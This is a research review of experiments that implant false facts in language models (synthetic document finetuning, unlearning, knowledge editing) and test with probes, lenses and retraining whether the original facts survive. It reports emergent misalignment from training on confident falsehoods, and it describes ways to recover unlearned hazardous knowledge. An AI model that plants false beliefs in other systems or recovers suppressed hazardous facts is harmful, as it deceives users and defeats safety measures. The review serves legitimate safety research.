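A probe can learn any difference between the true and false statements, even one unrelated to truth. If the false statements were all longer, the probe might measure only length. Researchers therefore also test the probe on other kinds of statements.

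Slocum and colleagues trained their standard probes on layer 35 of the finetuned Llama 70B model, using 200 true and false statements from DBpedia, a database of facts about real people, places and things. Each statement described something, such as a Colombian airline, gave two possible categories for it, and ended by choosing one. The probes also separated true from false statements in other collections of simple statements.

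### Standard probes on implanted facts

The researchers then applied the probes to 40 multiple-choice questions about each implanted fact. Each question offered the original and the implanted version, and was turned into two statements, one ending in each choice. The researchers counted how often the probe classified the implanted version as true and the original as false.

For most facts, the verdicts were usually inverted. The exceptions were the most egregious facts, which finetuned models also reject most readily in their answers.

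The inverted verdicts for the more plausible facts show which version the model treats as true in that context. They can't show that finetuning overwrote the original facts, because prompting inverted the verdicts too, and a prompted model still has every original fact in its weights.

The multiple-choice format may contribute to this. The model processes both options before it reaches the final letter, and may already predict one of them. A probe could therefore be detecting whether the letter matches the answer the model would have given, which adds little to asking the question directly. Slocum and colleagues also tried short chats in which the assistant stated one version of the fact. The probes classified the implanted facts as true less often there, but they also made many errors on the unmodified model, so they may be less accurate on chats.

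With the system prompt warning of finetuning on false facts, activations did differ between prompted models and models trained with synthetic document finetuning (SDF). Support for the implanted facts fell more in the prompted models, both in the probe results and in the models' answers.

### Probes trained to find implanted facts

An implanted false fact could resemble true statements overall and still differ from them in some detectable way. To look for such a difference, Slocum and colleagues used SDF to implant 20 false facts and 20 true ones in a single copy of Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller model. They also included 20 ordinary facts that they had not implanted. They trained a probe on layer 15 to separate true from false statements on 59 of the 60 subjects, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this with each subject left out in turn.

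These probes are called adversarial because their training data includes implanted false facts, correctly labelled "false", so the probe can use any feature those facts share. The data also includes implanted true facts, to keep the probe from simply learning to recognise subjects that came from synthetic documents.

The probes identified most of the implanted false facts. They failed on every fact about events after the training cutoff, and on three of the five about events before it.

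The facts from after the cutoff can't show whether original knowledge survives finetuning, because the model never learned the true versions. The three from before the cutoff are more informative, because the model had probably read accurate reports of those events. Yet the probes found no sign in its activations that it represented the false versions as false. Finetuning may have overwritten the original knowledge, or that knowledge may still be stored but not activated by the multiple-choice questions. The probes could also have missed a signal that appears only in another layer, or one that no weighted sum of activations can detect.

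When the researchers left the implanted true facts out of the probes' training data, the probes detected more of the false facts from before the cutoff, though they still largely missed two. Without those true facts as a control, a probe can rely on signs of synthetic training as well as signs of falsity.

### Why a distinguishable fact may still be believed

Slocum and colleagues warn that a model may represent an implanted fact differently without disbelieving it. The synthetic documents use words at different frequencies than ordinary text does, and the model trains on them last. Krasheninnikov and colleagues found in 2025 that activations carry information about how recently a model trained on something. The implanted true facts help control for both word frequency and recency, but they can't control for any difference in style between the documents for true facts and those for false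 ones.

The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to find out what an adversarial probe was detecting. This second network breaks activations down into many features, each of which responds to a fairly narrow kind of text. They compared the probe's direction with each feature's and examined the 20 strongest matches. A positive score in the table means the feature pushes the probe towards "true".

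| What the feature responds to | Score |
|---|---|
| False claims about geography and history | −0.36 |
| Conspiracy theories and unsupported claims | −0.29 |
| Impossible "what if" scenarios in physics | −0.26 |
| Cautious or traditional choices | +0.31 |
| Classification labels such as "true" and "false" | +0.33 |
| Things that are normal or typical | +0.34 |

The features for false claims and conspiracy theories look like signs of disbelief, but they may not come from the implanted facts, because the probe was also trained on true and false statements about the 20 ordinary subjects. The feature for normal things probably reflects the style of the synthetic documents, which use words expressing surprise much more often than web text. Training on documents that announce a surprising discovery could lead a model to represent the fact as unusual even if it fully accepts it. The feature for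 "what if" scenarios is harder to interpret. It might mean that the model treats the implanted facts as hypothetical, or just that some of them resemble such scenarios.

Minder and colleagues found that narrow finetuning leaves a bias in a model's activations, but this bias also need not indicate disbelief. Slocum and colleagues detected it even when the model was reading unrelated web text, where there was no claim for it to disbelieve. Mixing ordinary documents into the training data weakened the bias but preserved the belief, so the strength of the bias is a poor measure of disbelief.

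Researchers have no independent way to check whether a probe for belief is right. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that determining whether SDF has implanted a belief takes essentially the same methods as determining whether an ordinary model has one. An SDF model can therefore serve as a known case of false belief for testing a probe only if other evidence has already shown that it holds the belief.

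### Reading activations as words

Decoding activations into words doesn't require training a classifier on examples of true and false statements. The simplest method, the logit lens, takes activations from a middle layer and converts them into a next-token prediction the way the model normally converts the final layer's activations. This can work badly because it skips the remaining layers, which would have transformed the activations first.

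The Jacobian lens corrects for this. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output of a process changes when each input changes slightly. For each layer l, the lens uses a fitted matrix J_l that approximates the effect of that layer's activations on those of the final layer:

h_final ≈ J_l · h_l

The model's last step then converts the result into a ranking of tokens, which can include words that never appear in the model's answer.

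Ananya Sutradhar and Fabien Roger used this lens on Qwen3-8B in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*. They fitted it to the original model with 24 general texts, then counted how many of the ten highest-ranked tokens were words for falsity, such as "wrong", "mistaken" or their Chinese equivalents. They averaged this count over layers 16 to 28 of the model's 36. A score of 0.5 therefore means an average of half a falsity word among the top ten, not a 50% probability that the model considers the fact false.

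The tests covered the model that accepts facts from its prompt and 25 SDF models, each finetuned on a different false fact. A fact was placed in the marked section of the prompt, and the readout was taken just after it.

| Model | Fact in the prompt | Falsity words in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Original | True | 0.007 |
| Original | False | 0.534 |
| SDF | The false fact it was trained on | 0.006 |
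| SDF | False facts implanted in the other models | 0.324 |

The lens showed no more falsity words for an implanted fact in the SDF model trained on it than for a true fact in the original model. It still showed many for other false facts in the SDF models, so finetuning had not stopped the lens from working.

This doesn't contradict the results from the adversarial probes, which can use any difference between implanted and genuine facts. The lens detects only differences that push the model towards words for falsity. If the probes are using signs of surprise or recent training, both results could be correct. The experiments also used different models and different false facts.

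The result fits overwriting, but incomplete erasure could produce it too. The prompt states the false version and doesn't ask for the true one, so the model might never use the original fact, even if it is still stored. For a case like the gravity model, which rejected the cube law only when criticising a text, a readout taken during that task would be more informative.

### Cautions about the lens

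A low readout could mean that the model no longer treats a fact as false, or that it still does but finetuning has changed its activations so that the lens doesn't detect this. To test the second explanation, Sutradhar and Roger fitted a new lens to each trained model, and the results stayed the same.

Training also lowered the readout for false facts it did not cover. In the SDF models, the readout for false facts used to train other models was about 40% lower than in the original model. The drop was larger in the models trained to accept facts from the prompt. For a separate set of false statements in an ordinary system prompt, the readout was 1.74 in the original model and 0.31 to 0.34 in these models. They had learned to accept false facts only from the marked section, so some of the fall may reflect a general loss of scepticism.

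The readout also predicted behavior poorly in one model. Sutradhar and Roger compared it, fact by fact, with how often a model kept its false claim after a user challenged the claim twice. In the model trained to accept facts from its prompt, the two were unrelated before reinforcement learning (rank correlation +0.03). After reinforcement learning, the model gave up facts with higher readouts more often (−0.37). The researchers caution that larger models may have stronger prior knowledge and notice more conflicts with it.

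### Damage to the sense of what is real

SDF made models more willing to accept that invented things exist. Sutradhar and Roger asked whether various things were real or fictional, began the answer with "It is", and compared the probabilities of the next word:

p(e) = P("real") / (P("real") + P("fictional"))

They averaged this score over 24 real things and subtracted the average for 24 invented ones, such as a mineral called orrenite and the Ondari River. A difference of 1 would mean the model separated the two groups perfectly.

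The original model scored 0.938 and the SDF models averaged 0.620. Almost all the fall came from the invented things, whose average probability of being real rose from 0.008 to 0.343. For real things, it stayed about the same (0.946 before and 0.963 after). The models also remained good at recognising famous fiction such as Hogwarts, although the figure fell from 0.992 to 0.925.

SDF therefore seems to have weakened the models' doubts about unfamiliar names more than their knowledge of real things. This makes the evidence from activations harder to interpret, because if finetuning makes a model more likely to accept claims in general, an implanted fact may stop registering as false even though the model still stores the fact that contradicts it.

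### Whether finetuning changes storage or retrieval

Activations can also help to locate the change that finetuning makes. Each layer of a language model contains an attention component, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which many researchers regard as the main store of facts. For an input x, the MLP computes

m = f(W_K x), output = m W_V

Each row of the MLP matrix W_V is a value vector that pushes the model towards particular words. The coefficients m determine how strongly the MLP uses each value vector for the current input. On this account, finetuning could hide a fact by changing either the value vectors or the coefficients.

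Hong, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models*, tested this on models that had unlearned well-known concepts such as Harry Potter. They used Llama 2 and OLMo, each with about 7 billion weights, and two unlearning methods. One trains the model to prefer a different answer, while the other makes the target text less likely and protects the model's other text. They then restored one component at a time to its state in the original model, usually five layers at once, and measured how far the predictions returned:

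recovery = 1 − (difference from the original model after restoring ÷ difference before)

A score of 1 means that the restored model predicts the same tokens as the original.

| What they restored | Recovery |
|---|---|
| Value vectors | Below 0.001 |
| Attention outputs in middle or late layers | Above 0.3 to 0.4 |
| MLP coefficients in the last two or three layers | 0.8 or more |
| Coefficients and attention outputs together | Above 0.9 at best |

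Hong and colleagues conclude that unlearning changes how the model retrieves knowledge but leaves the stored knowledge in place. The last row is better evidence for this than the near-zero score for value vectors, because the model came close to its original predictions while still using the finetuned value vectors. The near-zero score could also occur if finetuning had damaged both the value vectors and their selection, since restoring only one might not help.

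Even that result could mean only that the unlearned models were expressing an answer supplied by the original model. The restored coefficients came from that model, which had learned the fact and may already have formed the answer by the last few layers. *TULIP* (2026), a study of unlearning, separates forming an answer from the later steps that turn it into words. It found that a model that had never learned a fact could carry out those later steps equally well.

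The distinction between storage and retrieval is also less clear than the equation suggests, because the coefficients depend on W_K, which is itself part of the weights. In the gravity example, a value vector that promotes the word "square" must remain for the model to discuss squares. The link between gravity and that word could lie in W_K or in the attention components. If finetuning removed that link, the original fact would be gone even if every value vector were intact.

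Hong and colleagues did not test SDF, which trains a model on a detailed alternative account. They also left out some smaller components, which had barely changed, though they say even small changes might matter.

### Edited models that return to the original answer

Research on weight editing gives more direct evidence that a route to the original answer survives. In *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025) edited facts in three models and put extra text before the question. For example, a model edited to name Donald Trump as president instead of Joe Biden gave the new answer when asked directly, but returned to the old one when the prompt first asked whether Biden was the president.

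After editing with AlphaEdit, Llama 3 with 8 billion weights gave the new answer to every direct question. It went back to the original answer in 72.53% of cases after a Wikipedia summary about that answer, and in 34.52% after a question naming it. The researchers selected test cases in which edited models were known to revert, so these figures don't estimate how often edits fail in general.

Xie and colleagues then copied activations from the run with the extra text into a run without it, one layer at a time. In early layers, the extra text weakened the new answer at the last word of the subject but did little to strengthen the original. The original answer became stronger than the new one in later layers, where certain parts of the attention mechanism moved it to the position from which the model predicts its next word. The researchers found similar behavior in models that had supposedly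 unlearned a fact.

This suggests that the edit changed an early step and left a later route open. But the extra text contains the original answer or points strongly to it, and attention can copy words from a prompt, so a model that had lost the fact might still repeat "Biden". Copying would be the likely explanation if the same kind of text about someone who was never president produced that person's name just as often. The AlphaEdit model described earlier is stronger evidence that the original fact survived, because it recalled the real name of the Kansas amendment without being given it in the prompt.

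### Copying activations into another model

Copying activations from the finetuned model into another model avoids giving the finetuned model the answer. In *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, Lee, Kim and Jo (2026) used three models: one trained on everything, one trained without the target facts, and one trained on the facts and then made to unlearn them. They ran the fully trained model on a sentence containing a target fact and replaced one layer's activations, at the positions where it predicts the answer, with activations from one of the other models. Then they measured how far the answer's log-probability fell.

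Activations from the model that never saw the fact show how large the fall should be if the knowledge is absent. The share erased at that layer is

erased share = fall with the unlearned model's activations ÷ fall with the never-trained model's activations

with results limited to between 0 and 1. If the two falls were 0.5 and 2.0, unlearning would have erased a quarter of what that layer contributed. The overall score averages the layers, with more weight on those where the second fall is larger.

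In models with known training, the score closely matched the share of target facts the model had not seen. It was 0.002 for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model that had seen every target fact, 0.496 for one that had missed half of them, and 1 for one that had seen none. In a separate group of 60 models, half of which had trained on the target facts, the score separated the two halves better than any of the 19 other measures tested.

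*TULIP* raises a general objection to such experiments. The model that receives the activations already stores the fact, so its later layers might supply an answer that the copied activations did not contain. Lee and colleagues partly deal with this by ignoring layers where activations from the model that was never trained on the fact cause almost no fall. At those layers, the receiving model can evidently supply the answer by itself.

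They also found that measures that only observe activations sometimes missed surviving knowledge. Unlearning had shifted the activations, but another model could still use them to produce the answer. A probe fitted before finetuning could miss surviving knowledge for the same reason. The amount of knowledge erased also varied with the type of prompt, even for a single unlearning method.

Applying this test to false-fact finetuning would require a model that had never learned the original fact. Such a model is impractical to get for the law of gravity but easy to get for facts about invented people. Another problem is that the finetuned model's activations might lower the original answer's probability by promoting the false answer, even if they still carried information about the original. To account for this, researchers could check whether the original answer remained more likely than other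 wrong answers that the model had never been taught.

### When a stored fact leaves no trace

The MLP equation shows how a fact could remain in the weights without affecting the activations. Suppose one value vector v is needed to produce the original fact, and its coefficient for a particular prompt is zero. The vector then contributes

0 × v = 0

to the layer's output. No probe, lens or copying experiment could find the fact from that output, however accurate the method, because the activations would be the same whatever v contained. Another prompt might make the coefficient large and bring the fact back.

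Testing more prompts makes researchers less likely to miss a stored fact, but they cannot try every prompt. Retraining partly avoids this problem by changing the weights.

A positive result is also ambiguous when the fact can be derived from others, because the model may have inferred it in earlier layers instead of recalling it. It could help to check whether the inverse square law becomes detectable in earlier or later layers than the orbital facts that imply it, although the order would not prove that the model had used those facts.

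## Evidence from varying the training data

Most of the tests so far examine a model after training. They can detect signs of the original fact but provide little evidence of why it survived. To learn why, researchers can keep the false fact the same and change how they teach it.

### One false fact taught in two ways

*Knowingly Wrong* takes this approach with Qwen3.6-27B. The researchers started with 20 candidate facts and kept the 12 that the unmodified model clearly believed. The other eight were about events after its training cutoff.

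For each fact they wrote 120 questions that assumed neither version. Those about Brexit included a request to plan a weekend in Paris for someone living in London. The model then answered the questions under two kinds of system prompt:

- The instructed version told it to answer incorrectly on this one topic, always on the basis that Remain had won the referendum, and never to acknowledge that this was false.
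- The immersive version described a world in which Remain had won, including what followed from that, and told the model that it knew this to be true.

Before finetuning, the researchers removed the system prompts and discarded any answer that gave or hinted at the true version. The finetuning data therefore contained only questions and confident false answers, with no instruction to answer incorrectly and no description of the other world.

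The two sets of answers differed in wording, but not in any way that marked one set as lies. A classifier that counted words told them apart 89% of the time on facts it had trained on, but only 60% of the time on a new fact, where guessing would give 50%.

### The surviving-belief margin

To measure what remained of the original fact, the researchers used the probe-based measure mentioned earlier:

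margin = (mean(true) − mean(false)) / s

where mean(true) is the average score of statements giving the original fact, mean(false) is the average for statements giving the implanted one, and s is the standard deviation of scores on unrelated control prompts. Dividing by s makes different facts comparable. If the true statements averaged 1.5, the false ones 0.5, and s were 0.5, the margin would be 2. At zero the probe favors neither version, and below zero it favors the implanted one.

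The margin measures how strongly the model holds the original fact before finetuning, and what the paper calls surviving belief afterwards. All the finetuned models asserted the false fact, but immersive training pushed the margin below zero for most facts, while instructed training did not.

How a fact is taught can therefore change how much of the original shows up in the activations, even when the claim and the questions stay the same. But the result doesn't show whether the original was stored or inferred. Immersive answers also describe the consequences of the false fact, so training on them may change some of the premises from which a model could infer the true one. For example, a model that retains the fact that the European Union has 27 members could infer that Britain left. If training also changed that number, the margin might fall because the model had lost a premise, even if the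 referendum result was stored as strongly as before.

A negative margin isn't proof of overwriting either, since prompting alone can invert a probe's verdicts.

### Answers, choices and probe scores that disagree

In another experiment in the same paper, the researchers trained models on many wrong answers at once, in arithmetic, trivia, cooking and the rules of sports. They sorted the answers into five levels of wrongness. For a question about where to see the Eiffel Tower, a mildly wrong answer was Madrid, while an answer at the top level was that the tower is floating in the Gulf of Mexico.

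They then tested each finetuned model on new questions in three ways. Its written answers were about as wrong as the ones it had trained on. But when it had to choose between the true answer and one from each level of wrongness, it still gave the true answer a higher probability. The more wrong the training answers were, the less clearly the truth probe separated similarly wrong answers from true ones.

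A researcher who looked only at the written answers would conclude that the model had lost the true answers, but the multiple-choice probabilities would suggest that they were intact. The paper calls this disagreement internal inconsistency.

This result is weaker evidence about overwriting than it first appears, because the test questions were new. Training had never contradicted the answers to those questions, so it was unlikely to erase them. The model could have learned a general tendency to write wrong answers, which the multiple-choice format did not trigger. The 12 single facts give better evidence, because in each case the researchers tested the model on the same fact they had trained it to deny.

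### Surviving belief and misalignment

*Knowingly Wrong* is mainly about emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that finetuning a model on harmful data in one narrow area can make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Finetuning on confident falsehoods with no harmful content can have the same effect. When the training data was arithmetic, the share of misaligned answers rose from 4% to over 60% as the training answers became more wrong.

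For the single facts, the researchers compared each instructed model's surviving-belief margin with its rate of misaligned answers. The correlation was 0.96 on Betley and colleagues' questions and 0.77 on a second set, which the paper names after the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). Models that still represented the original fact as true while asserting the false one were the most misaligned. Pluto showed more misalignment than its margin predicted. The paper also reports 0.96 for a calculation that leaves Pluto out, so the 0.96 on Betley and colleagues' questions may exclude it too.

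On the AISI questions, immersive training caused less misalignment than instructed training for 11 of the 12 facts and tied for the fact about mitochondria. On the other set of questions, it caused less for all 12. The gap was wide for Pluto, mitochondria and the largest ocean, but almost disappeared for a few news events, such as Jon Fosse's Nobel Prize.

The researchers suggest that misalignment comes from asserting something the model still represents as false, but a correlation across 12 facts can't establish this. If they are right, unexpected misbehavior could indicate that the original fact survived finetuning.

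With only 12 facts, an observed correlation of 0.77 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about 0.35 to 0.93. The facts also differ in more than their margins. A blatant falsehood contradicts a strongly held belief, so more of that belief may survive. Training on blatant falsehoods might also cause misalignment directly, by teaching the model to be careless with the truth. Residual belief and misalignment would then rise together without either causing the other.

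Becoming dishonest might instead cause a model to retain the original fact, because a model that learns to act as a liar can produce every training answer without changing what it represents as true.

Comparing the two versions of the same fact gives better evidence than the correlation because it removes the differences between facts. But even at equal margins, misalignment rose more slowly in the immersive models, so some other difference between the answers must matter. A more direct test would be to strengthen the original fact in one copy of a model, then finetune both copies on identical false answers. If the strengthened copy kept a larger margin and became more misaligned, surviving belief would be a more likely cause.

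All of these models were trained on question-and-answer pairs with LoRA. The researchers did not test synthetic document finetuning (SDF), so nobody yet knows whether the relationship holds for models trained that way, such as the one taught the cube law of gravity.

### Documents that deny their own claims

A training document can also state that its central claim is false. In May 2026, researchers reported that models trained on such documents usually come to believe the claim anyway, and named the effect negation neglect.

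Researchers used six invented claims, including that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics. For each claim, they generated documents that presented it as true, then added several sentences before and after the text to warn that the story was fabricated. They finetuned a separate copy of Qwen3.5, a model with 397 billion weights, on each claim's documents and asked it 50 questions about the claim. The table gives the average share of answers that treated the claims as true.

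| How the model met the claim | Answers treating it as true |
|---|---|
| Not at all | 2.5% |
| Documents with warnings, placed in the prompt | 15.3% |
| Documents with warnings, used for finetuning | 88.6% |
| Documents without warnings, used for finetuning | 92.4% |

The warnings made almost no difference during finetuning, although the model could evidently understand them, because it mostly rejected the claims when it read the same documents in a prompt. Repeating a warning before and after every sentence that mentioned the claim didn't help much either. In a smaller Qwen model, labels such as "fiction" or "3% likely to be true" also failed, and belief rose from 12% to above 97%.

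Two changes worked better. Training on documents that also gave the correct version, for example by naming Noah Lyles as the real winner, reduced belief to 39.9%. Training on documents that put the denial inside the sentence ("Ed Sheeran did not win") reduced it to 0% for one claim and 7% for another.

The training loss may explain why a separate warning and a denial inside the sentence have different effects. A separate warning adds tokens to predict, but the model still has to predict every sentence that asserts the claim. When the denial is inside the sentence, the model has no such assertion to learn.

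A model that names Lyles after finetuning on the corrected documents might have kept its original memory, or it might have learned the name again from the corrections. A test for residual beliefs therefore has to keep the true fact out of the training text.

Slocum and colleagues had earlier tested shorter disclaimers on their synthetic documents. Even a preamble that identified the false parts weakened belief only in the egregious facts. In the later study, warnings did little to prevent belief even in a claim as absurd as Sheeran's gold medal. That study used longer warnings but also different models and documents, so it is unclear why the results differ.

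Slocum and colleagues trained a model on 40,000 paraphrases of an article describing SDF, then used SDF to implant false facts. The model believed those facts as firmly as it did without this general knowledge of the method.

The instruction to pretend, described earlier, did protect the original beliefs when Slocum and colleagues put it in their training chats. The same instruction at the top of a document completely blocked only the egregious facts. Slocum and colleagues think the chats gave the model a role to learn, so the changes went into that role and left its normal beliefs alone. The instructed answers in *Knowingly Wrong* might work similarly, since they came from a model that had been told to answer incorrectly, though the finetuned model never saw that instruction.

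### Which solution training prefers

A model trained on documents that make a claim and also say it is false can learn to predict them in at least two ways. It can start treating the claim as true in general, or keep treating it as false and learn that such documents assert it. The study that described negation neglect tested whether training favors one of these, using the false claim that Mount Vesuvius erupted in 2015.

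In the first phase, the researchers finetuned a model on the documents with repeated warnings, together with 150 questions about the claim. The unmodified model had supplied the answers to these questions, so they either denied the eruption or didn't mention it. The finetuned model learned to predict the documents while continuing to reject the claim. In the second phase, the researchers trained it on the documents alone, and it soon began to assert that the eruption had happened.

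The model could fit the documents without this change. By the end of the first phase, its loss on unseen documents had fallen from 2.00 to 1.12, the same loss as a model trained without the questions. Both solutions therefore predicted the text equally well, but ordinary training moved the model towards the one in which the claim was true.

The researchers call this an inductive bias, meaning a tendency of training to arrive at one solution when others fit the data equally well. They don't explain where the bias comes from and describe their account as partial, but it does show that a model can deny a claim and still predict documents that assert it.

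Another short experiment, which they left out of the paper, suggests that the bias might not operate when the prompt already describes the claim. They put a paragraph describing the claim in the user's message, excluded that paragraph from the loss, and trained the model to write the document as a reply. The model did not adopt the belief at all. It could presumably predict the document from the paragraph, so training would put little pressure on it to store the claim in its weights.

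### The amount and variety of text

With ordinary documents, more text generally produces a stronger belief. Slocum and colleagues trained models on between 500 and 40,000 documents and found that belief in the false fact usually appeared between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or roughly 1 to 5 million tokens. Belief in the more plausible facts was largely established by 10,000 documents, while belief in the egregious ones continued to strengthen with more.

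They also kept the amount of training constant while reducing the number of different documents, so the model saw each one more often. This hardly affected belief in the plausible facts but weakened belief in the egregious ones. For a false claim about "ignore" comments in computer code, cutting the number of documents from 40,000 to 2,000 lowered belief, as measured by open questions, from 80% to 50%. Replacing a strongly held fact seems to take more distinct documents as well as more training steps.

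The variety of the training documents mattered most in indirect tests. Slocum and colleagues kept the number of documents at 40,000 and varied the number of different prompts used to generate them. With the least variety, the model trained only on paraphrases of the universe context. It did about as well on direct questions as a model trained on varied documents, but it used the false fact much less in tasks that depended on it indirectly. A model trained on paraphrases might therefore repeat the false fact when asked directly and still rely on the original fact elsewhere.

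The content of the documents affected belief more than their realism did. Rewriting poor documents to agree with the universe context, or to support the false fact more directly, strengthened belief considerably, while making them more realistic did little. Replacing invented experts with real ones, or removing the experts, had no effect. Plainer language weakened belief on some tests, especially when the model had to compare two technical accounts.

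Greater belief in a false fact doesn't necessarily mean that more of the original fact has been overwritten. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, the belief score of the model that learned to accept facts from its prompt rose from 0.65 after training on 100 facts to 0.86 after 10,000, although none of that training contradicted the true versions of the facts used to test it.

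The effects of model size and prior plausibility are similarly hard to interpret. Larger models took up false facts at least as readily as smaller ones, perhaps because they learn more from each document. Slocum and colleagues found especially strong belief in GPT-4.1, which they trained on synthetic chats because OpenAI offered no way to train it on plain documents.

The probability that the unmodified model gave to the false option predicted finetuning's success well, but the model's own rating of the claim's plausibility from 1 to 10 predicted it poorly. A model's stated opinion therefore seems to be a poor guide to how firmly a fact is stored in its weights. The probability measure still can't distinguish a strong memory of the fact from extensive supporting knowledge, because either would make the false option improbable.

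### Facts that fade without disappearing

Finetuning can also stop a model from giving facts that the new text never contradicts. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) taught a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model 20 invented facts, one after another. One was that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. They taught each fact either by repeating a single statement in two formats or through 24 varied examples, such as rewordings, questions and consequences.

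After training on the last fact, the model answered 1% of questions about the earlier facts correctly if all the training had used repeated statements, and 46% if it had used varied examples. To find out whether the earlier or the later training mattered, O'Neill and colleagues taught the model one fact and then ten others, and changed the training method separately for the first fact and for the ten that followed.

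| How the model learned the first fact | Ten later facts taught by repetition | Ten later facts taught by varied examples |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated statement | 9.0% | 47.8% |
| Varied examples | 7.8% | 44.2% |

The figures measure correct answers about the first fact. Whether the model still answered correctly depended almost entirely on how the researchers taught the later facts. Repetition also changed the weights more, which may explain part of the difference.

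Even when the model could no longer answer any question about a fact taught by repetition, the sentence stating that fact kept a median of 69% of the log-probability it had gained when the model learned it. About two-thirds of the wrong answers contained material from a fact taught later, so newer facts may have interfered with older ones. O'Neill and colleagues caution that they tracked only one sentence per fact and did not show that the lost answers could be recovered.

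These facts came from finetuning, whereas an original fact comes from pretraining and usually has many more connections. Still, the result shows that a model can lose almost all ability to answer questions about an arbitrary fact and remain measurably more likely to produce the sentence that states it. Inference is unlikely to explain this, because nobody could infer Zorvathine's melting behavior from general knowledge.

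### Replacement or two competing versions

*Rote Learning Considered Useful* (2025) gives a direct count of how often both versions survive. Its researchers trained a 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model on altered versions of facts and then tested it with ten prompts for each type of fact. These were the results for facts that it had known beforehand:

| Answers after training | Share of known facts |
|---|---|
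| Only the altered version | 29.1% |
| Both versions, depending on the prompt | 37.2% |
| Only the original version | 12.2% |
| Neither version | 21.4% |

After the training, the model still gave the original answer to at least one prompt for about half of the facts. Some of those answers may have been lucky guesses, since it also gave the correct answer for 7.1% of the facts it had not known before training, but luck at that rate would not explain most of them. Most often, the model could give either the original answer or the false one.

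Together, the experiments suggest that a false fact is most likely to replace the original when the original was weakly held and the training text is plentiful, varied and consistent about what follows from the falsehood. Warnings attached to the text do little to prevent this. Both versions are more likely to remain when the false fact contradicts basic knowledge, when the text repeats the claim without elaborating on it, or when the model can treat the falsehood as part of a role. By these criteria, a model trained on the false cube law of gravity probably keeps both versions. The training documents were varied and detailed, but the cube law contradicts one of the best-known laws in physics.

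"Replace" here means only that the usual tests no longer detect the original belief. The conditions that favor replacement also tend to make the original harder to infer, because a detailed and consistent false story changes the surrounding facts too. Teaching arbitrary facts in both the instructed and the immersive style would help separate this effect from a weakening of the memory itself. If immersive training lowered the surviving-belief margin as much for the founding year of the World Health Organization as for the law of gravity, it would have to be weakening the memory, since the year can't be inferred from other facts.

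## Evidence from retraining on other facts

Retraining changes a model's weights, so it can bring out a stored fact that no prompt has reached, but it can also teach the model that fact. If a model gives the right founding year for the World Health Organization after finetuning on a text that states it, we can't tell whether the year was still stored in its weights or the model learned it again from the text. Deeb and Roger avoid this problem by retraining a model on some facts and testing it on others.

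### How the retraining test works

They call the test retraining on T (RTT). It has five steps:

1. Collect facts that the model knows and that are independent, so that someone who has all but one of them still can't guess the last.
2. Split them at random into a training set, T, and a validation set, V.
3. Make the model unlearn the facts in both sets.
4. Finetune the unlearned model on the true facts in T.
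5. Ask it about the facts in V.

Suppose T includes the release of Pac-Man in 1980, and V includes Juan Carlos I becoming King of Spain in 1975. Knowing the first date does not help a model work out the second. If the unlearned model got the second date wrong but gets it right after the fourth step, the information must already have been in the weights, because the retraining text did not supply it. Retraining only made the model more likely to give the kind of answer that unlearning had suppressed.

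This reasoning fails if T and V share information, or if retraining makes the model a better guesser. The 31.2% accuracy mentioned earlier is a check on both problems, because it came from a model that had never learned the birthdays in V. No such model exists for facts from pretraining, so the independence of T and V in that case depends on how carefully the researchers chose the facts.

Deeb and Roger summarize the result as a recovery rate:

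recovery rate = accuracy on V of the unlearned model after RTT ÷ accuracy on V of the original model after RTT

The original model goes through the same retraining, so practice with the question format should help both models.

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, give figures for a worked example. They ran the test on Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, using questions about the dates of events. The original model scored 68.4%. Unlearning with representation misdirection (RMU) cut this to 33.0%, and retraining raised it to 64.3%:

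64.3 ÷ 68.4 = 0.94

The recovery rate is therefore about 94%. This is an approximation, because the 68.4% comes from the original model without retraining.

A model that has lost all of the knowledge can still have a recovery rate above zero by guessing. With four options, guessing scores 25%, which here would be a recovery rate of 37%. Subtracting chance from both scores gives (64.3 − 25) ÷ (68.4 − 25) = 0.91, compared with 0.94 uncorrected. The correction is small here because most of the knowledge returned, but it is much larger when recovery rates are low.

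Some later studies, including *Beyond Superficial Forgetting* (2025), instead report the increase in accuracy after retraining, which is about 31 points for the model in the example. This increase excludes facts that unlearning never suppressed, which Deeb and Roger's ratio includes.

### Results for facts from pretraining

Deeb and Roger mainly used Llama 3 with 8 billion weights. They tested four sets of facts, each with 628 facts in T and 157 in V.

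| Dataset | Example | Where the model learned it |
|---|---|---|
| Years (events of the 20th century) | Juan Carlos I became King of Spain in 1975 | Pretraining |
| MMLU (a broad test of knowledge) | A wattmeter's moving-coil circuit should have a high resistance | Pretraining |
| WMDP-Deduped (hazardous biology and cybersecurity) | Linux's "seccomp" mode restricts a program's system calls | Pretraining |
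| Random Birthdays (invented people) | Aidan Li was born in 1965 | Finetuning |

To make the facts independent, they divided MMLU into broad categories with little in common and drew T and V from different categories. For WMDP, they removed questions that tested skills or resembled other questions, which left 785 of the 3,260 questions.

They unlearned the facts from plain statements but retrained and tested with multiple-choice questions, because unlearning should remove a fact and not just one way of expressing it. They tried six learning rates, reported the best, and averaged over two choices of V, with a margin of error of up to about 5.5 percentage points.

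The test covered three unlearning methods: RMU, gradient difference, and training on random incorrect answers. Gradient difference combines gradient ascent on the unwanted facts with ordinary training on material the model should keep. Deeb and Roger set the strength of each method so that accuracy on the material to keep fell by no more than 5%.

For all three methods, the recovery rate on the three pretrained datasets was above 88%. Stronger unlearning made little difference. Even when RMU on the Years questions was so strong that accuracy on the material meant to be kept dropped to 25%, accuracy on V was still high after retraining. Protecting other knowledge during unlearning therefore does not fully explain why the facts survived.

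### Training on random incorrect answers

Training on random incorrect answers is the most like false-fact finetuning of the three methods. Deeb and Roger trained the model on a text for every wrong option. For Juan Carlos's accession, which was in 1975, the texts gave the years 1971, 1973 and 1978.

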